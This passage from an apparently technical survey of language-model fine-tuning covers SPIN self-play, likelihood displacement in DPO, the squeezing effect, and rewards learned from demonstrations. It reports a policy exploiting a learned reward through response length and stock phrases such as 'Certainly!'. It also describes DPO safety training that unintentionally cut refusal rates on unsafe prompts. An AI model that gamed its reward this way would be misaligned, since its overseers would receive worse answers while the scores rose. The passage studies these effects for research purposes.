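The October 2026 tutorial by Zeng and colleagues contains a much worse result for repeated rounds. The experiment is older, since *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) has the same MT-Bench scores. The experiment started from Mistral-7B-SFT-Beta, another version of Mistral-7B with SFT on UltraChat, and compared SPIN with a method that trains a separate reward model and then the policy in each round.

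| Model | First turn | Second turn | MT-Bench average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5.66 | 5.09 | 5.37 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 6.75 | 5.56 | 6.16 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 3.18 | 3.41 | 3.29 |
| Explicit reward, round 1 | 6.71 | 5.96 | 6.33 |
| Explicit reward, round 2 | 7.01 | 6.19 | 6.60 |

The first round of SPIN also improved this model, by 0.79 points compared with 0.52 in the original experiments. In the second round, the original model gained another 0.19 points, while this one lost 2.87.

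In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, SPIN's second round seems to have damaged the model's ability to write answers much more than its ability to choose between them. After that round, the model's leaderboard average was 59.84, almost the same as the starting model's 60.03, but GSM8K had fallen from 39.88 to 24.79, while ARC had risen from 58.10 to 62.97 and TruthfulQA from 42.96 to 53.37. ARC and TruthfulQA are multiple-choice tests, scored by comparing the probabilities the model gives to ready-made answers, whereas GSM8K and MT-Bench require the model to write its own. GSM8K also requires the final answer in a fixed format, so some of the lost points may reflect bad formatting rather than bad arithmetic.

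Several differences in setting could explain why the two second rounds ended so differently:

- **Step length.** The tutorial's account of the experiment gives neither a learning rate nor a β for SPIN. The tutorial's default optimiser is AdamW, not RMSProp as in the original experiments. A longer effective step could have carried the policy past the expert's distribution.
- **Reused samples.** The original second round trained on an even mixture of new and old samples. In the earlier recursion for exact rounds with β = 0.1, small errors grow ninefold per round with new samples only, but by a factor of about 2.2 with this mixture. If the rerun used only new samples, it had less protection against overshooting.
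- **Prompt format.** The original experiments trained on the first exchange of each dialogue, with a fixed template around the prompt. A mismatch between the templates used for training and testing could harm written answers. It would have to get worse with training, however, since the first round improved both turns.

None of these explanations has been tested. SPIN also declined in the later rounds of the T-SPIN experiments, but only slightly.

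The explicit-reward method's leaderboard average rose in both rounds, from 60.03 to 61.73 and then to 62.76. Its policy step used online DPO with the reward model as the judge, so a response is pushed down for having a low reward, not merely because the policy generated it. The method also generates more text than SPIN and trains a second model, so its advantage over SPIN cannot be attributed to fresher samples.

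The same paper tried repeated rounds on summaries of Reddit posts. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia model learned from 10,000 summaries written by a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning. After SFT, the small model won 24% of comparisons with the large one, and the rounds of reward and policy training raised this to 33%. No run used a single reward model with the same total policy training, so it is again unclear how much of the gain came from refreshing the reward model's training pairs.

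### When the new samples are already correct

As a model improves, more of its fresh samples are good answers, but SPIN still lowers their probability. Spreadsheet formulas make this easy to measure, because a computer can run a formula and check its result. Xie (2026), in *Formula SPIN*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to turn questions about a table into formulas. After SFT with LoRA, the model had four rounds of self-play. The first round used 50,000 samples, and each later round used 100,000, half of them from the round before.

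FormulaSPIN runs every sampled formula and weights it by the outcome. A formula with the wrong result gets the full weight, while one with the right result in a different form, such as A1+A2+A3 in place of SUM(A1:A3), gets at most 0.25. Exact copies of the demonstration and formulas that fail to run get no weight. The learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁷ for three rounds and 1 × 10⁻⁷ for the fourth, and β rose from 0.1 to 5.0.

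| Round | FormulaSPIN, exact match | FormulaSPIN, correct result | Ordinary SPIN, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 68.2% | 81.1% | 68.2% |
| 1 | 70.1% | 82.5% | 68.5% |
| 2 | 72.5% | 84.7% | 71.9% |
| 3 | 74.1% | 86.9% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 74.9% | 87.1% | 70.6% |

FormulaSPIN's scores level off after the fourth round, while ordinary SPIN peaks in the second round and then declines. The first-round gap is uncertain, because both methods score 68.5% in Xie's direct comparison, but FormulaSPIN scores 70.1% in the main results, which are averages over three runs.

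Xie attributes the decline to correct formulas that ordinary SPIN treats as mistakes. The same formula can be the demonstration for one question and the rejected sample for another, so the two updates work against each other. In FormulaSPIN's first round, 71.4% of the model's samples matched the demonstration exactly and 83.9% gave the right result. Ordinary SPIN would push down all the samples that differed from the demonstration, but 44% of them were correct. By the fourth round, this share had reached 51%.

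Part of FormulaSPIN's improvement is stylistic. When Xie gave no weight to correct formulas written in a different form from the data set's, only 70.1% of the model's formulas were exact matches, but 86.9% still gave correct results, almost as many as with the full method. Lowering the probability of these alternatives mainly teaches the model to write formulas the way the data set does.

A chatbot's answers usually can't be checked this way. SPIN lowers the probability of a model's response even when it is as good as the demonstration, and this happens more often as the model improves. Solving this problem requires a reward, a judge or a test that can recognise a good sample, so refreshing samples more often is not enough.

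### What sampling costs

The SPIN paper reports run times on eight A100 GPUs. Generating 64 responses took 6.69 seconds, and training on 64 pairs took 10 seconds. At that rate, generating responses to 50,000 prompts takes 1.45 hours per round. Training took 4.32 hours in the first round and 8.64 hours in each later round, which used twice as many pairs. Over four rounds, generation was about 16% of the total time.

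Dividing the same prompts among more rounds adds little time. IRFT generates 50,000 responses over two passes whether it uses one round or five, though five rounds require more switches between generation and training. Sampling a new response every time a demonstration is used takes longer, because two passes then need 100,000 responses. At SPIN's speeds, the total time for the first round would rise about 25%, from 5.8 to 7.2 hours, before counting the time lost to switching at every step.

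*Asynchronous training* avoids much of the waiting by generating responses on some GPUs while others train. In SPIN's first round, generation takes 11.6 GPU-hours. About three additional GPUs could generate the responses during the 4.32 hours of training, which would shorten the round by a quarter. However, every response would then come from a slightly outdated model. *Semi-online training* has the same drawback but is simpler, since it updates the model that generates the samples only after a certain number of training steps. IRFT with several rounds is an example.

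The IRFT scores suggest that a short delay in refreshing samples does little harm when updates are small. With a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, refreshing after 780, 1,250 or 6,250 steps made no consistent difference. A delay of a few dozen steps should matter even less, although this may not hold for larger updates or for losses that push harder on the sampled response.

The balance between generation and training also depends on the task. Longer responses make generation slower relative to training, because the model samples one token at a time. A high success rate makes many samples redundant. In FormulaSPIN's first round, only about one in nine sampled formulas ran and gave a wrong result, and by the fourth round only one in ten did. Formulas are short and quick to generate, but with long chains of reasoning, the same success rate would mean spending a lot of time generating responses that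 contribute almost nothing to the update.

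## Why can the demonstrated response become less likely?

A paired update widens the gap between the log-probabilities of the demonstrated response and the model's own sample, but both can fall while the gap widens. This happens when the two responses depend on the same parameters, so that making the sample less likely also makes the demonstration less likely. The lost probability goes to responses outside the pair. Sometimes these are harmless rewordings, but in one safety experiment they were answers to requests that the model used to refuse.

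### The inner-product condition

Write s⁺ for the score of the favoured response and s⁻ for the score of the other. A small step η(s⁺ − s⁻) changes the log-probability of any response by about the inner product of the step with that response's score:

- favoured response: η ( ‖s⁺‖² − ⟨s⁺, s⁻⟩ )
- other response: η ( ⟨s⁺, s⁻⟩ − ‖s⁻‖² )

The difference between the two changes is η‖s⁺ − s⁻‖², which is never negative, so the log-probability margin cannot shrink. But the favoured response becomes less likely whenever

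⟨s⁺, s⁻⟩ > ‖s⁺‖²,

that is, whenever its score has a larger inner product with the other response's score than with itself. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, derive this condition and call the underlying dependence *gradient entanglement*. DPO's logistic weight multiplies both changes by the same positive number, so it doesn't affect their signs. The condition can hold only if s⁻ is longer than s⁺, which Yuan and colleagues often observed in practice. If the inner product exceeds ‖s⁻‖² instead, both responses become more likely.

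In a model with two parameters, suppose the favoured response has the score (1, 0) and the other has (2, 1). The step is η[(1, 0) − (2, 1)] = η(−1, −1), so the favoured log-probability falls by η and the other falls by 3η, which widens the margin by 2η. An SFT term of weight 1 adds η(1, 0), making the step η(0, −1). The favoured log-probability then stays the same, and the other falls by η.

Suppose these are the scores of y3, the demonstration, and y1, the model's sample, in the three-response example. All three responses start with probability 1/3 and their scores must average to zero, so y2 has the score (−3, −1). Its log-probability rises by 4η, even though y2 does not appear in the update. If each response's logit is the inner product of the two parameters with its vector, a step of size 0.1 raises y2's probability from 0.33 to 0.48 and lowers y3's to 0.29 and y1's to 0.24.

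### Separate logits and shared parameters

None of this can happen in the table of independent logits used in earlier sections. There the step adds η to the demonstration's logit and subtracts η from the sample's, so the demonstration's log-probability changes by about

η ( 1 − π(y⁺|x) + π(y⁻|x) ),

which is never negative. With three equally likely responses, two different scores have an inner product of −1/3 and a squared length of 2/3, far from the danger zone. Yuan and colleagues prove the same for one-token responses in a language model whose last layer is the only part being trained.

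The problem returns with longer responses because the preferred and rejected responses share tokens. Suppose the two are identical except for one word in the middle. The tokens before that word contribute the same gradient to both scores, so their contributions cancel. At the differing word, the update works as it does in the table. After that word, training raises each token's probability in the preferred response's context and lowers the same token's probability in the rejected response's nearly identical context. The downward push is stronger wherever the token was less likely.

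If a later token has probability 0.9 after the preferred word and 0.7 after the rejected one, the two pushes on its logit are 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 upwards and 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 downwards. Yuan and colleagues' formula treats the two contexts as sharing their logits. With a vocabulary of two tokens, it implies that each such token lowers the preferred response's log-probability by 0.04η, while the differing word raises it by η if the two words started out equally likely. An identical ending of more than 25 such tokens would therefore make the preferred response less likely overall.

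Yuan and colleagues tested the prediction by training GPT-2 small with DPO to label the sentiment of tweets. When the responses were single words, "Positive" or "Negative", the preferred response became more likely. When both responses continued with the same words, the preferred response became less likely, and its probability fell further when the shared ending was longer. However, the measured gradients in these runs did not cross the threshold, a discrepancy they attribute to the first-order approximation. The experiment is thus better evidence for the effect of shared tokens than for the exact condition. On summaries of Reddit posts, with Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, DPO lowered the log-probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses.

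### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term *likelihood displacement* for a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses. They found it even when training on a single prompt with one-token responses. This doesn't contradict the theorem about the last layer, because they trained the whole model.

A language model computes a token's logit as the inner product of a hidden vector, which depends on the text so far, and the token's own fixed-length vector. Training on a pair moves the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two tokens mean nearly the same thing, the subtraction removes most of what their vectors share, and the remainder may point towards the vector of an unrelated token. The two-parameter example has this structure, with the parameters as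 the hidden vector and (1, 0), (2, 1) and (−3, −1) as the tokens' vectors.

In experiments by Razin and colleagues, a model had to say whether it agreed with a statement. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs with different prompts, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as lowercase "yes" became more likely.

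The same thing happened in safety training. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses from the model for each unsafe prompt and labelled refusals as preferable to compliance. The models already refused most of these prompts, so in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals, and the one with the higher reward-model score was labelled as preferred. DPO on these pairs was meant to make the models refuse, but it reduced the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The drops on held-out prompts were similar.

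To predict which pairs cause displacement, Razin and colleagues add up the hidden vectors at every position of each response. With H⁺ and H⁻ for the two sums, their *centred hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score is

⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖².

The CHES score applies the inner-product condition to hidden vectors instead of scores, and computing it takes only one pass through the data. The researchers trained models on subsets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of rated chatbot answers. The higher a subset's CHES score, the more the probability of the preferred responses fell. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict these drops.

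Pairs for different prompts also affect each other. In an experiment from *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, one training step on a single pair made the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. It also made responses similar in meaning to the preferred one more likely, but barely affected unrelated responses. In the same way, lowering the probability of a rejected response to one prompt can lower the probability of a similar preferred response to another. Razin and colleagues likewise show that additional training pairs can make the preferred response's probability fall further.

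### The squeezing effect

A second mechanism depends on how unlikely the rejected response already is. Suppose training only lowers the probability of one response, y⁻, in a softmax with independent logits. A step of size η against the gradient of log π(y⁻) subtracts η(1 − π(y⁻)) from the logit of y⁻ and adds η π(y) to the logit of every other response y. The most likely of these other responses therefore gets the largest increase.

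If three responses have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, pushing down the last one with a step of 1 changes them to 0.956, 0.043 and 0.002. The first response gains probability, and the second loses about half of its own even though nothing pushed it down directly. Pushing down the first response instead changes the probabilities much less, to 0.88, 0.11 and 0.01.

Ren and Sutherland (2024) call this the *squeezing effect* in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. They prove that the pushed-down label always loses probability and that the most likely of the other labels always gains it. The remaining labels tend to lose probability when the distribution is sharply peaked, and they lose more when the pushed-down label was already unlikely.

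In a paired update at a single position, the scores of the favoured and rejected tokens contribute the same probabilities with opposite signs, so the squeezing cancels and the update is safe in the tabular case. But once two responses have diverged, each continues in its own context, and nothing cancels the downward push on the rejected one. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that their proof covers only the negative gradient, and they leave its interaction with the positive gradient to later work.

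Ren and Sutherland tracked where the probability went in models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 preference pairs. During DPO, the log-probabilities of the preferred response, the rejected one, rephrasings of both and unrelated sentences all declined, while those of the model's own top choices rose. They recorded the log-probability of the most likely next token at each position along the preferred response, and the sum of these rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. For comparison, SFT raised the log-probability of the preferred response from −130 to −90. The most likely tokens don't necessarily form a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that concentrating probability on them could explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after DPO. More SFT before DPO made the distribution more peaked and the decline during DPO faster.

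### Do fresh samples make it milder?

When each demonstration is paired with a fresh sample and the two get equal constant weights, the update matches SFT on average, so on average it makes the demonstration more likely. In the two-parameter example, the sample is y1, y2 or y3 with equal probability, and the demonstration's log-probability changes by −η, +4η or 0 respectively, which averages to +η. A single update can still make the demonstration less likely, as happens here when the sample is y1.

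Stale samples remove this protection. If training keeps using samples from the uniform starting policy, the average step stays at η(1, 0) even as the policy changes, and it raises y1's logit twice as fast as y3's. The probability of y3 rises from 0.33 to 0.38 when the step sizes total 0.28, then falls. At a total of 1, it is 0.27 and the probability of y1 is 0.73. Fresh samples would have contained y1 more often as it became more likely, and so pushed it back down.

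Another reason Ren and Sutherland expect fresh samples to help is that a model rarely generates responses to which it assigns very low probability. In a simulation with 50 classes, when they lowered the probability of the most likely class, the probability moved to other likely classes and the rest hardly changed. When they instead lowered a class with a probability of about 10⁻⁵, a single class absorbed the probability, and even fairly likely classes lost some. Their evidence is indirect, since they did not track language models trained on fresh samples because the responses change with every generation.

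The refusal experiment is evidence against this, since both responses in each pair came from the model being trained. But the samples matched the current model only at the start of training. More importantly, a judge chose which response to push down, so the zero average doesn't hold even on the first step. Two samples from one model are also often similar, as in the many pairs where both responses were refusals.

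GRPO, which scores groups of the model's own responses, has a similar problem. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports that correct responses often become less likely or only slightly more likely, and calls both outcomes *lazy likelihood displacement*. For models that use search tools, *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) derives that the problem is worse when the model considers the incorrect responses unlikely, or when their hidden vectors resemble those of correct responses. Fresh sampling makes very unlikely incorrect responses rarer, but it doesn't make incorrect responses less similar to correct ones.

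### Comparing the remedies

Most remedies change the ratio between the two scores' multipliers. In the two-parameter example, the demonstration rises only if its multiplier is more than 2 times the sample's, and the sample falls only if the ratio is below 2.5. The table gives the changes in log-probability, in units of η:

| Update | Demonstration | Sample | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain paired update | −1 | −3 | +2 |
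| plus an SFT term of weight 1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| plus an SFT term of weight 1.2 | +0.2 | −0.6 | +0.8 |
| plus an SFT term of weight 2 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| weight 0.45 on the sample | +0.1 | −0.25 | +0.35 |
| weight 0.3 on the sample | +0.4 | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| each score divided by its length | +0.11 | −0.24 | +0.34 |

If the correction is too large, the sample also becomes more likely, and the range that works differs from pair to pair. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose dividing each score by its norm. To first order, this makes the favoured response more likely and the other less likely unless the two scores point in the same direction, but it requires computing the two gradients separately.

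One remedy is to add an SFT term to the loss, as RPO does with DPO. With β = 0.1, DPO's weight is 0.05 at the start of training, so an SFT weight of 0.05 would be enough to stop the fall in the example. In Yuan and colleagues' summarisation runs, the methods with an explicit term for the preferred response all raised its log-probability. In the refusal experiment, an SFT term prevented the drop in refusals.

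**DPO-Positive.** Pal and colleagues designed this method to act only when it is needed. As Yuan and colleagues write it, the loss subtracts a penalty from the margin inside DPO's log-sigmoid:

λ · max( 0, log π_ref(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁺|x) ).

The penalty is zero as long as the preferred response is at least as likely as under the reference model. Below that level, the ratio of the multipliers rises from 1 to 1 + λ/β, so λ must exceed β in the example. The policy starts at the reference model, where the penalty is zero, so the method does not prevent the initial fall in the preferred response's likelihood. In the summarisation runs, the method raised the preferred response's log-probability overall.

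**A smaller weight on the negative response.** DPO's margin depends on probability ratios, so lowering a rejected response's probability from 0.02 to 0.01 adds as much as raising a preferred response's from 0.3 to 0.6. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that the rejected term can dominate training for this reason. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, traces the squeezing effect to rejected responses that are already unlikely, and finds that DPO's logistic weight often fails to shrink their gradient enough. But the negative term is also useful. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) reports runs that removed one of the two terms at different stages of DPO. It concludes that each term restrains the other, and suggests that the negative term may help DPO generalise better than SFT.

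Ren and Sutherland avoid unlikely negatives by running SFT on both the preferred and rejected responses before DPO. A 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way won 47% of comparisons with a model given ordinary SFT before either went through DPO. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with GPT-3.5 as the judge and 60% with Claude 3 Haiku.

Razin and colleagues filtered out similar pairs, keeping only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. This raised refusal rates more than the SFT term did. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates dropped again when they kept more. Filtering therefore discards most of the data, at least when the model's samples are as similar as these were.

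Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, argue against discarding such data. They sorted UltraFeedback pairs by the gap between the two responses' quality ratings and found that DPO did worse on pairs with small gaps. Running DPO on the other pairs, then SFT on the preferred responses from the small-gap pairs, gave better results than discarding the small-gap pairs. The two findings are compatible because pairs with similar ratings are not necessarily similar in wording or hidden vectors, and an SFT step on a good response is useful even if the comparison with its partner is not.

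*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) proposes the KL penalty as a cause. If t is the ratio of a response's probability to its reference probability, the penalty on that response is proportional to t log t, which is smallest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. The paper proves that the DPO loss is as consistent with a problem that penalises only the responses in the data as with one that penalises all responses. If some response outside the data has at least as high a reward as every response in the data, the optimum of the first problem gives each response in the data at most 1/e times its reference probability. The paper's method, SquaredPO, replaces t log t with ½(log t)², which is smallest at t = 1.

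They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preferred and rejected summaries for four epochs. Of the preferred responses that became less likely under DPO in the first epoch, 99.63% fell further in every later epoch, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. The table gives win rates against the starting model:

| Epochs | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

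SquaredPO avoided the decline but hardly improved on the starting model. Part of its advantage may come from the choice of β = 0.01. With β that small, DPO's logistic weight falls to 0.27 only after the log-odds of the pair have grown by 100. SquaredPO's weight falls that far once the rejected response has dropped to about 3% of its reference probability, if the preferred response's probability hasn't changed.

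### When a fall is harmless

Making a response less likely does no harm if equally good ones replace it, as when "yes" replaces "Yes". Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general instruction following, and infer that displacement is probably benign in many such cases. A preferred response may also be only the better of two mediocre ones. Yuan and colleagues point out that when both responses come from a model still in training, it is unclear whether the preferred one should become more likely.

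The standard is stricter for demonstrations, because the paired update is supposed to make them more likely. A fall in the likelihood of one training example can still be harmless if earlier SFT had made its exact wording too likely. A fall in the average log-probability of held-out demonstrations is more serious, because it means the policy is moving away from the expert's distribution.

The damage is greatest on tasks with few acceptable responses. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four studies in which DPO tended to reduce performance on mathematics and reasoning, and connects this to the small number of correct responses. If a correct solution to such a task loses probability, most of the responses that could gain that probability are wrong.

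## What does a reward learned from demonstrations measure?

A reward trained to separate demonstrations from model samples measures how much more typical a response is of the demonstrator than of the model. It tracks quality only as far as the demonstrations and samples differ in quality. Length, formatting and favourite phrases can separate them just as well, and a policy can raise its reward by copying the demonstrator's habits in these.

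### A phrase that gives the source away

Suppose an expert opens 60% of answers with "Certainly!" and is correct 90% of the time. The model uses the phrase in 5% of its answers and is correct 70% of the time. For both, the phrase and correctness are independent. The ideal reward is the log of the ratio between the expert's and the model's probabilities, so the two properties contribute separate terms that add up:

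| Answer | With the phrase | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| correct | 2.74 | −0.61 |
| wrong | 1.39 | −1.96 |

A wrong answer with the phrase gets a higher reward than a correct answer without it. The reward accurately measures where an answer came from, because here the phrase is a better clue to its origin than correctness is.

Rewarding the phrase does little harm if training stops at the expert's distribution. With a KL penalty of weight β = 1 towards the original model, the optimal policy uses the phrase in 60% of its answers and is correct 90% of the time, like the expert. With β = 0.5, these figures rise to 98% and 97%. Optimising past the expert's distribution improves accuracy but also makes the model overuse the phrase, because both raise the reward. A real reward network may also learn to reward the phrase before it learns to reward correctness, in which case stronger optimisation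 mostly makes the phrase more frequent.

### When the model's sample is better

The same ratio gives rewards the wrong sign once the model is more accurate than its demonstrator. If 80% of the demonstrations are correct but 90% of the model's answers are, a correct answer gets a reward of log(0.8/0.9) = −0.12 and a wrong one gets log(0.2/0.1) = 0.69. More data would make these estimates more precise but would not correct their signs.

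A single pair can mislead even if the expert is better on average. The paired update pushes down the model's answer whatever its quality. SPIN, for example, pushed down correct spreadsheet formulas. In their reward-learning method, Zeng and colleagues also treat every demonstration as the preferred response, which they consider reasonable if the expert data are high-quality.

That assumption can fail even with a strong demonstrator. *InverseRLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) trained GPT-2 on GPT-4's answers to prompts that test harmlessness. After SFT, GPT-2's answers scored higher than GPT-4's under a public reward model. A classifier trained to separate the demonstrations from the SFT model's samples would therefore have given higher scores to the source that the reward model rated worse.

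### Comparing two versions of one model

Sun and van der Schaar leave the demonstrations out of the reward model's training data to avoid cues that the model cannot copy. They first run SFT on the demonstrations, then train a classifier to distinguish the SFT model's samples (positive examples) from the initial model's samples (negative examples). The classifier's log-odds serve as the reward. The two models share most of their tendencies in wording and format, so the classifier has to rely on what SFT changed.

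They compared this reward, which is based on two versions of one model, with three others. Two used the demonstrations as positive examples and samples from either the initial model or the SFT model as negative ones, and the third was learned from human preference labels. GPT-4 supplied 25,600 demonstrations for the harmlessness task and 42,700 for a helpfulness task, on which they trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. They then used each reward to select the best of N samples from the SFT model. Public reward models scored the responses selected with this reward higher than those selected with the other two demonstration-based rewards, and as high as or higher than those selected with the preference-based reward.

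GPT-4 also judged the selected responses. The table gives wins, ties and losses in percent for the first method in each row:

| Comparison | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-based selection against plain SFT | 68 / 15 / 18 | 93 / 4 / 3 |
| Preference-based selection against plain SFT | 49 / 26 / 25 | 94 / 4 / 2 |
| Demonstration-based against preference-based selection | 42 / 35 / 23 | 32 / 30 / 38 |

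The demonstration-based reward did better on harmlessness and somewhat worse on helpfulness. GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the results, so a bias toward its own style could explain some of the wins over plain SFT.

The method removes only the cues that SFT fails to teach. If SFT raises the use of "Certainly!" from 5% to 50%, the phrase still separates the two models, with a margin of 2.94 instead of the original 3.35. A perfect classifier would learn log(π_SFT/π_0), where π_0 is the initial model, which is the SFT model's implicit reward for β = 1 with the initial model as the reference. Anyone with both models can compute this directly, so any advantage of the trained classifier must come from how it generalises from limited samples.

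### A reward with eight features

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) presents PARED, a method whose reward depends on only eight numbers describing each response: a helpfulness score, a harmlessness score, five topic proportions and the length. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model supplies the two scores. A logistic classifier uses these features, their squares and their pairwise products to separate demonstrations from model samples. The reward is log D, where D is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a response is a demonstration. The classifier has only 44 coefficients besides the intercept, so a developer can inspect each one.

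In the main experiments, GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children, and each audience had its own classifier. One test used the classifiers to choose among 16 responses by GPT-OSS-20B. The classifiers scored a random demonstration higher than a random model response 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. Yet the response they chose beat another random candidate in only 54% of decided comparisons for adults and 63% for children. Recognising the source was thus much easier than choosing the better of two answers from the same source. Wiliński and colleagues suggest that the 16 candidates were too similar for selection to help much.

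The reward was more useful for training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each trained model with the original on 800 held-out prompts, and the table gives win rates without ties:

| Further training | Starting from the original model | Starting after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 79.0% |
| DPO, demonstrations against model samples | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| reinforcement learning on the two Gemma scores | 72.4% | 73.8% |
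| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

When training started from the original model, PARED did no better than reinforcement learning without demonstrations, which maximised the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. Much of PARED's gain may therefore come from the Gemma evaluator. When training started after SFT, maximising the average score made the model worse while PARED improved it, which is better evidence that the demonstrations added information. But this did not hold for a Gemma 3-4B policy, where maximising the average score after SFT reached 75.9% and PARED reached 61.8%.

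Closer imitation does not fully explain the gains either. When training started from the original Qwen model, the distance between its features and those of the demonstrations fell by about 69%. In the runs that started after SFT, the distance grew, even though one of those runs produced the model with the highest win rate.

### How a length cue took over

The eight features made it easy to trace why responses grew too long. When Wiliński and colleagues fitted the classifier once and kept it fixed, training after SFT raised the average response from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. The classifiers for both audiences had positive coefficients on length and squared length, so longer responses always received a higher reward, leaving aside interactions with other features. For the adult classifier, this increase in length adds about 2.4 to the log-odds of the label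 "demonstration", which multiplies the odds by more than ten.

By the end, the classifier scored a random demonstration higher than a random model response only 7.6% of the time, but the model's win rate had fallen from 79.0% after SFT to 58.1%.

Refitting the classifier on recent samples stopped this. Once the model's answers were longer than the demonstrations, length no longer identified the expert. The average length settled near 648 tokens, and the win rate rose to 85.8%. Removing length from the features worked almost as well, with win rates of 83.7% for a fixed classifier and 84.6% for a refitted one. Refitting is more useful when nobody knows in advance which cue the policy will exploit.

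### Adversarial training

Refitting the reward as the policy changes is a form of the adversarial imitation that GAIL introduced. Its objective differs from that of SFT. If the classifier is perfect and its log-odds serve as the reward, the policy's average reward is

average over y ~ π of log( π_E(y|x)/π(y|x) ) = −D_KL(π‖π_E).

Raising this average lowers the KL divergence from the policy to the expert, while SFT lowers the divergence from the expert to the policy. Both divergences are zero when the policy equals the expert, but minimising them can produce different policies if the model cannot represent the expert exactly.

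Suppose the expert gives y1, y2 and y3 with probabilities 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49, and a very limited model has to choose between two policies:

| Policy | Divergence that SFT lowers | Divergence that adversarial training lowers |
|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| (0.02, 0.02, 0.96) | 1.24 | 0.58 |

SFT selects the uniform policy, which covers both good answers but gives the poor one, y2, a third of the time. Adversarial training selects the policy that nearly always gives y3, which is an advantage when one good answer is enough but a drawback when variety matters.

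The expert's probabilities are usually unknown, but a classifier can estimate the ratio from text alone. The method therefore suits distillation from a closed model, which a developer can query but not inspect, as in the experiments with GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 demonstrations. Sun and van der Schaar trained their classifier only once because adversarial training is known to be unstable and compute-intensive, but Wiliński and colleagues saw no instability with their small classifier.

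Cai and colleagues use adversarial training to teach reasoning without a program that checks answers. Their method, RARO, uses one language model as both the policy and the *critic*. The policy reasons and answers a question. The critic then reasons about that answer alongside the expert's, and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. The critic receives a reward of 1 for picking the expert's answer and a smaller reward for a tie. The policy receives a reward of 1 when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's, and some reward for a tie.

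The tie option matters most when the two answers are hard to tell apart, because a critic forced to choose can only guess, which makes the policy's reward random. If the critic receives a reward of 0.6 for a tie, its best strategy is to declare one whenever its confidence is below 60%. The policy then receives the same reward for each tie, which adds no noise to its training. Cai and colleagues found the tie option crucial to performance. They also train the critic on stored answers from earlier policies to keep it from losing the ability to detect cues it learned earlier.

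The critic still gets more reward for picking the expert's answer, even when the policy's answer is better. But the results suggest that the critic learned something about quality. RARO was more accurate than the best methods without a checker, by 13.7 percentage points on Countdown, a task of combining four integers to make 24, and by 8.2 points on DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems. The baselines included SFT and three rounds of DPO that preferred demonstrations to model samples. Accuracy on these tasks does not depend on style, and a Countdown answer leaves little room for stylistic cues. On poetry, RARO's win rate against expert poems was 19.1 points higher than the best baseline's, but GPT-5 judged the poems, so style could have contributed.

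A checker and a learned reward can also complement each other. Zeng and colleagues describe how DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained only on rule-based rewards, mixed languages in its answers. A correctness check does not penalise this mixing, but a comparison with demonstrations can. According to Wiliński and colleagues, *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines a checker with a classifier that is refitted during training. The classifier preserves properties of the demonstrations and makes the checker harder to exploit.

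### RFT on Anthropic-HH

Comparing RFT with SFT on the same demonstrations directly tests whether an explicit reward helps. Li and colleagues made this comparison on Anthropic-HH, a collection of response pairs with human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. They first trained Pythia-1.4B with SFT on all 160,000 preferred responses. They then used Beaver, a public reward model with 7 billion parameters, to select the 10,000 highest-scoring responses as demonstrations for a second stage of either SFT or RFT. The RFT reward model had 1 billion parameters.

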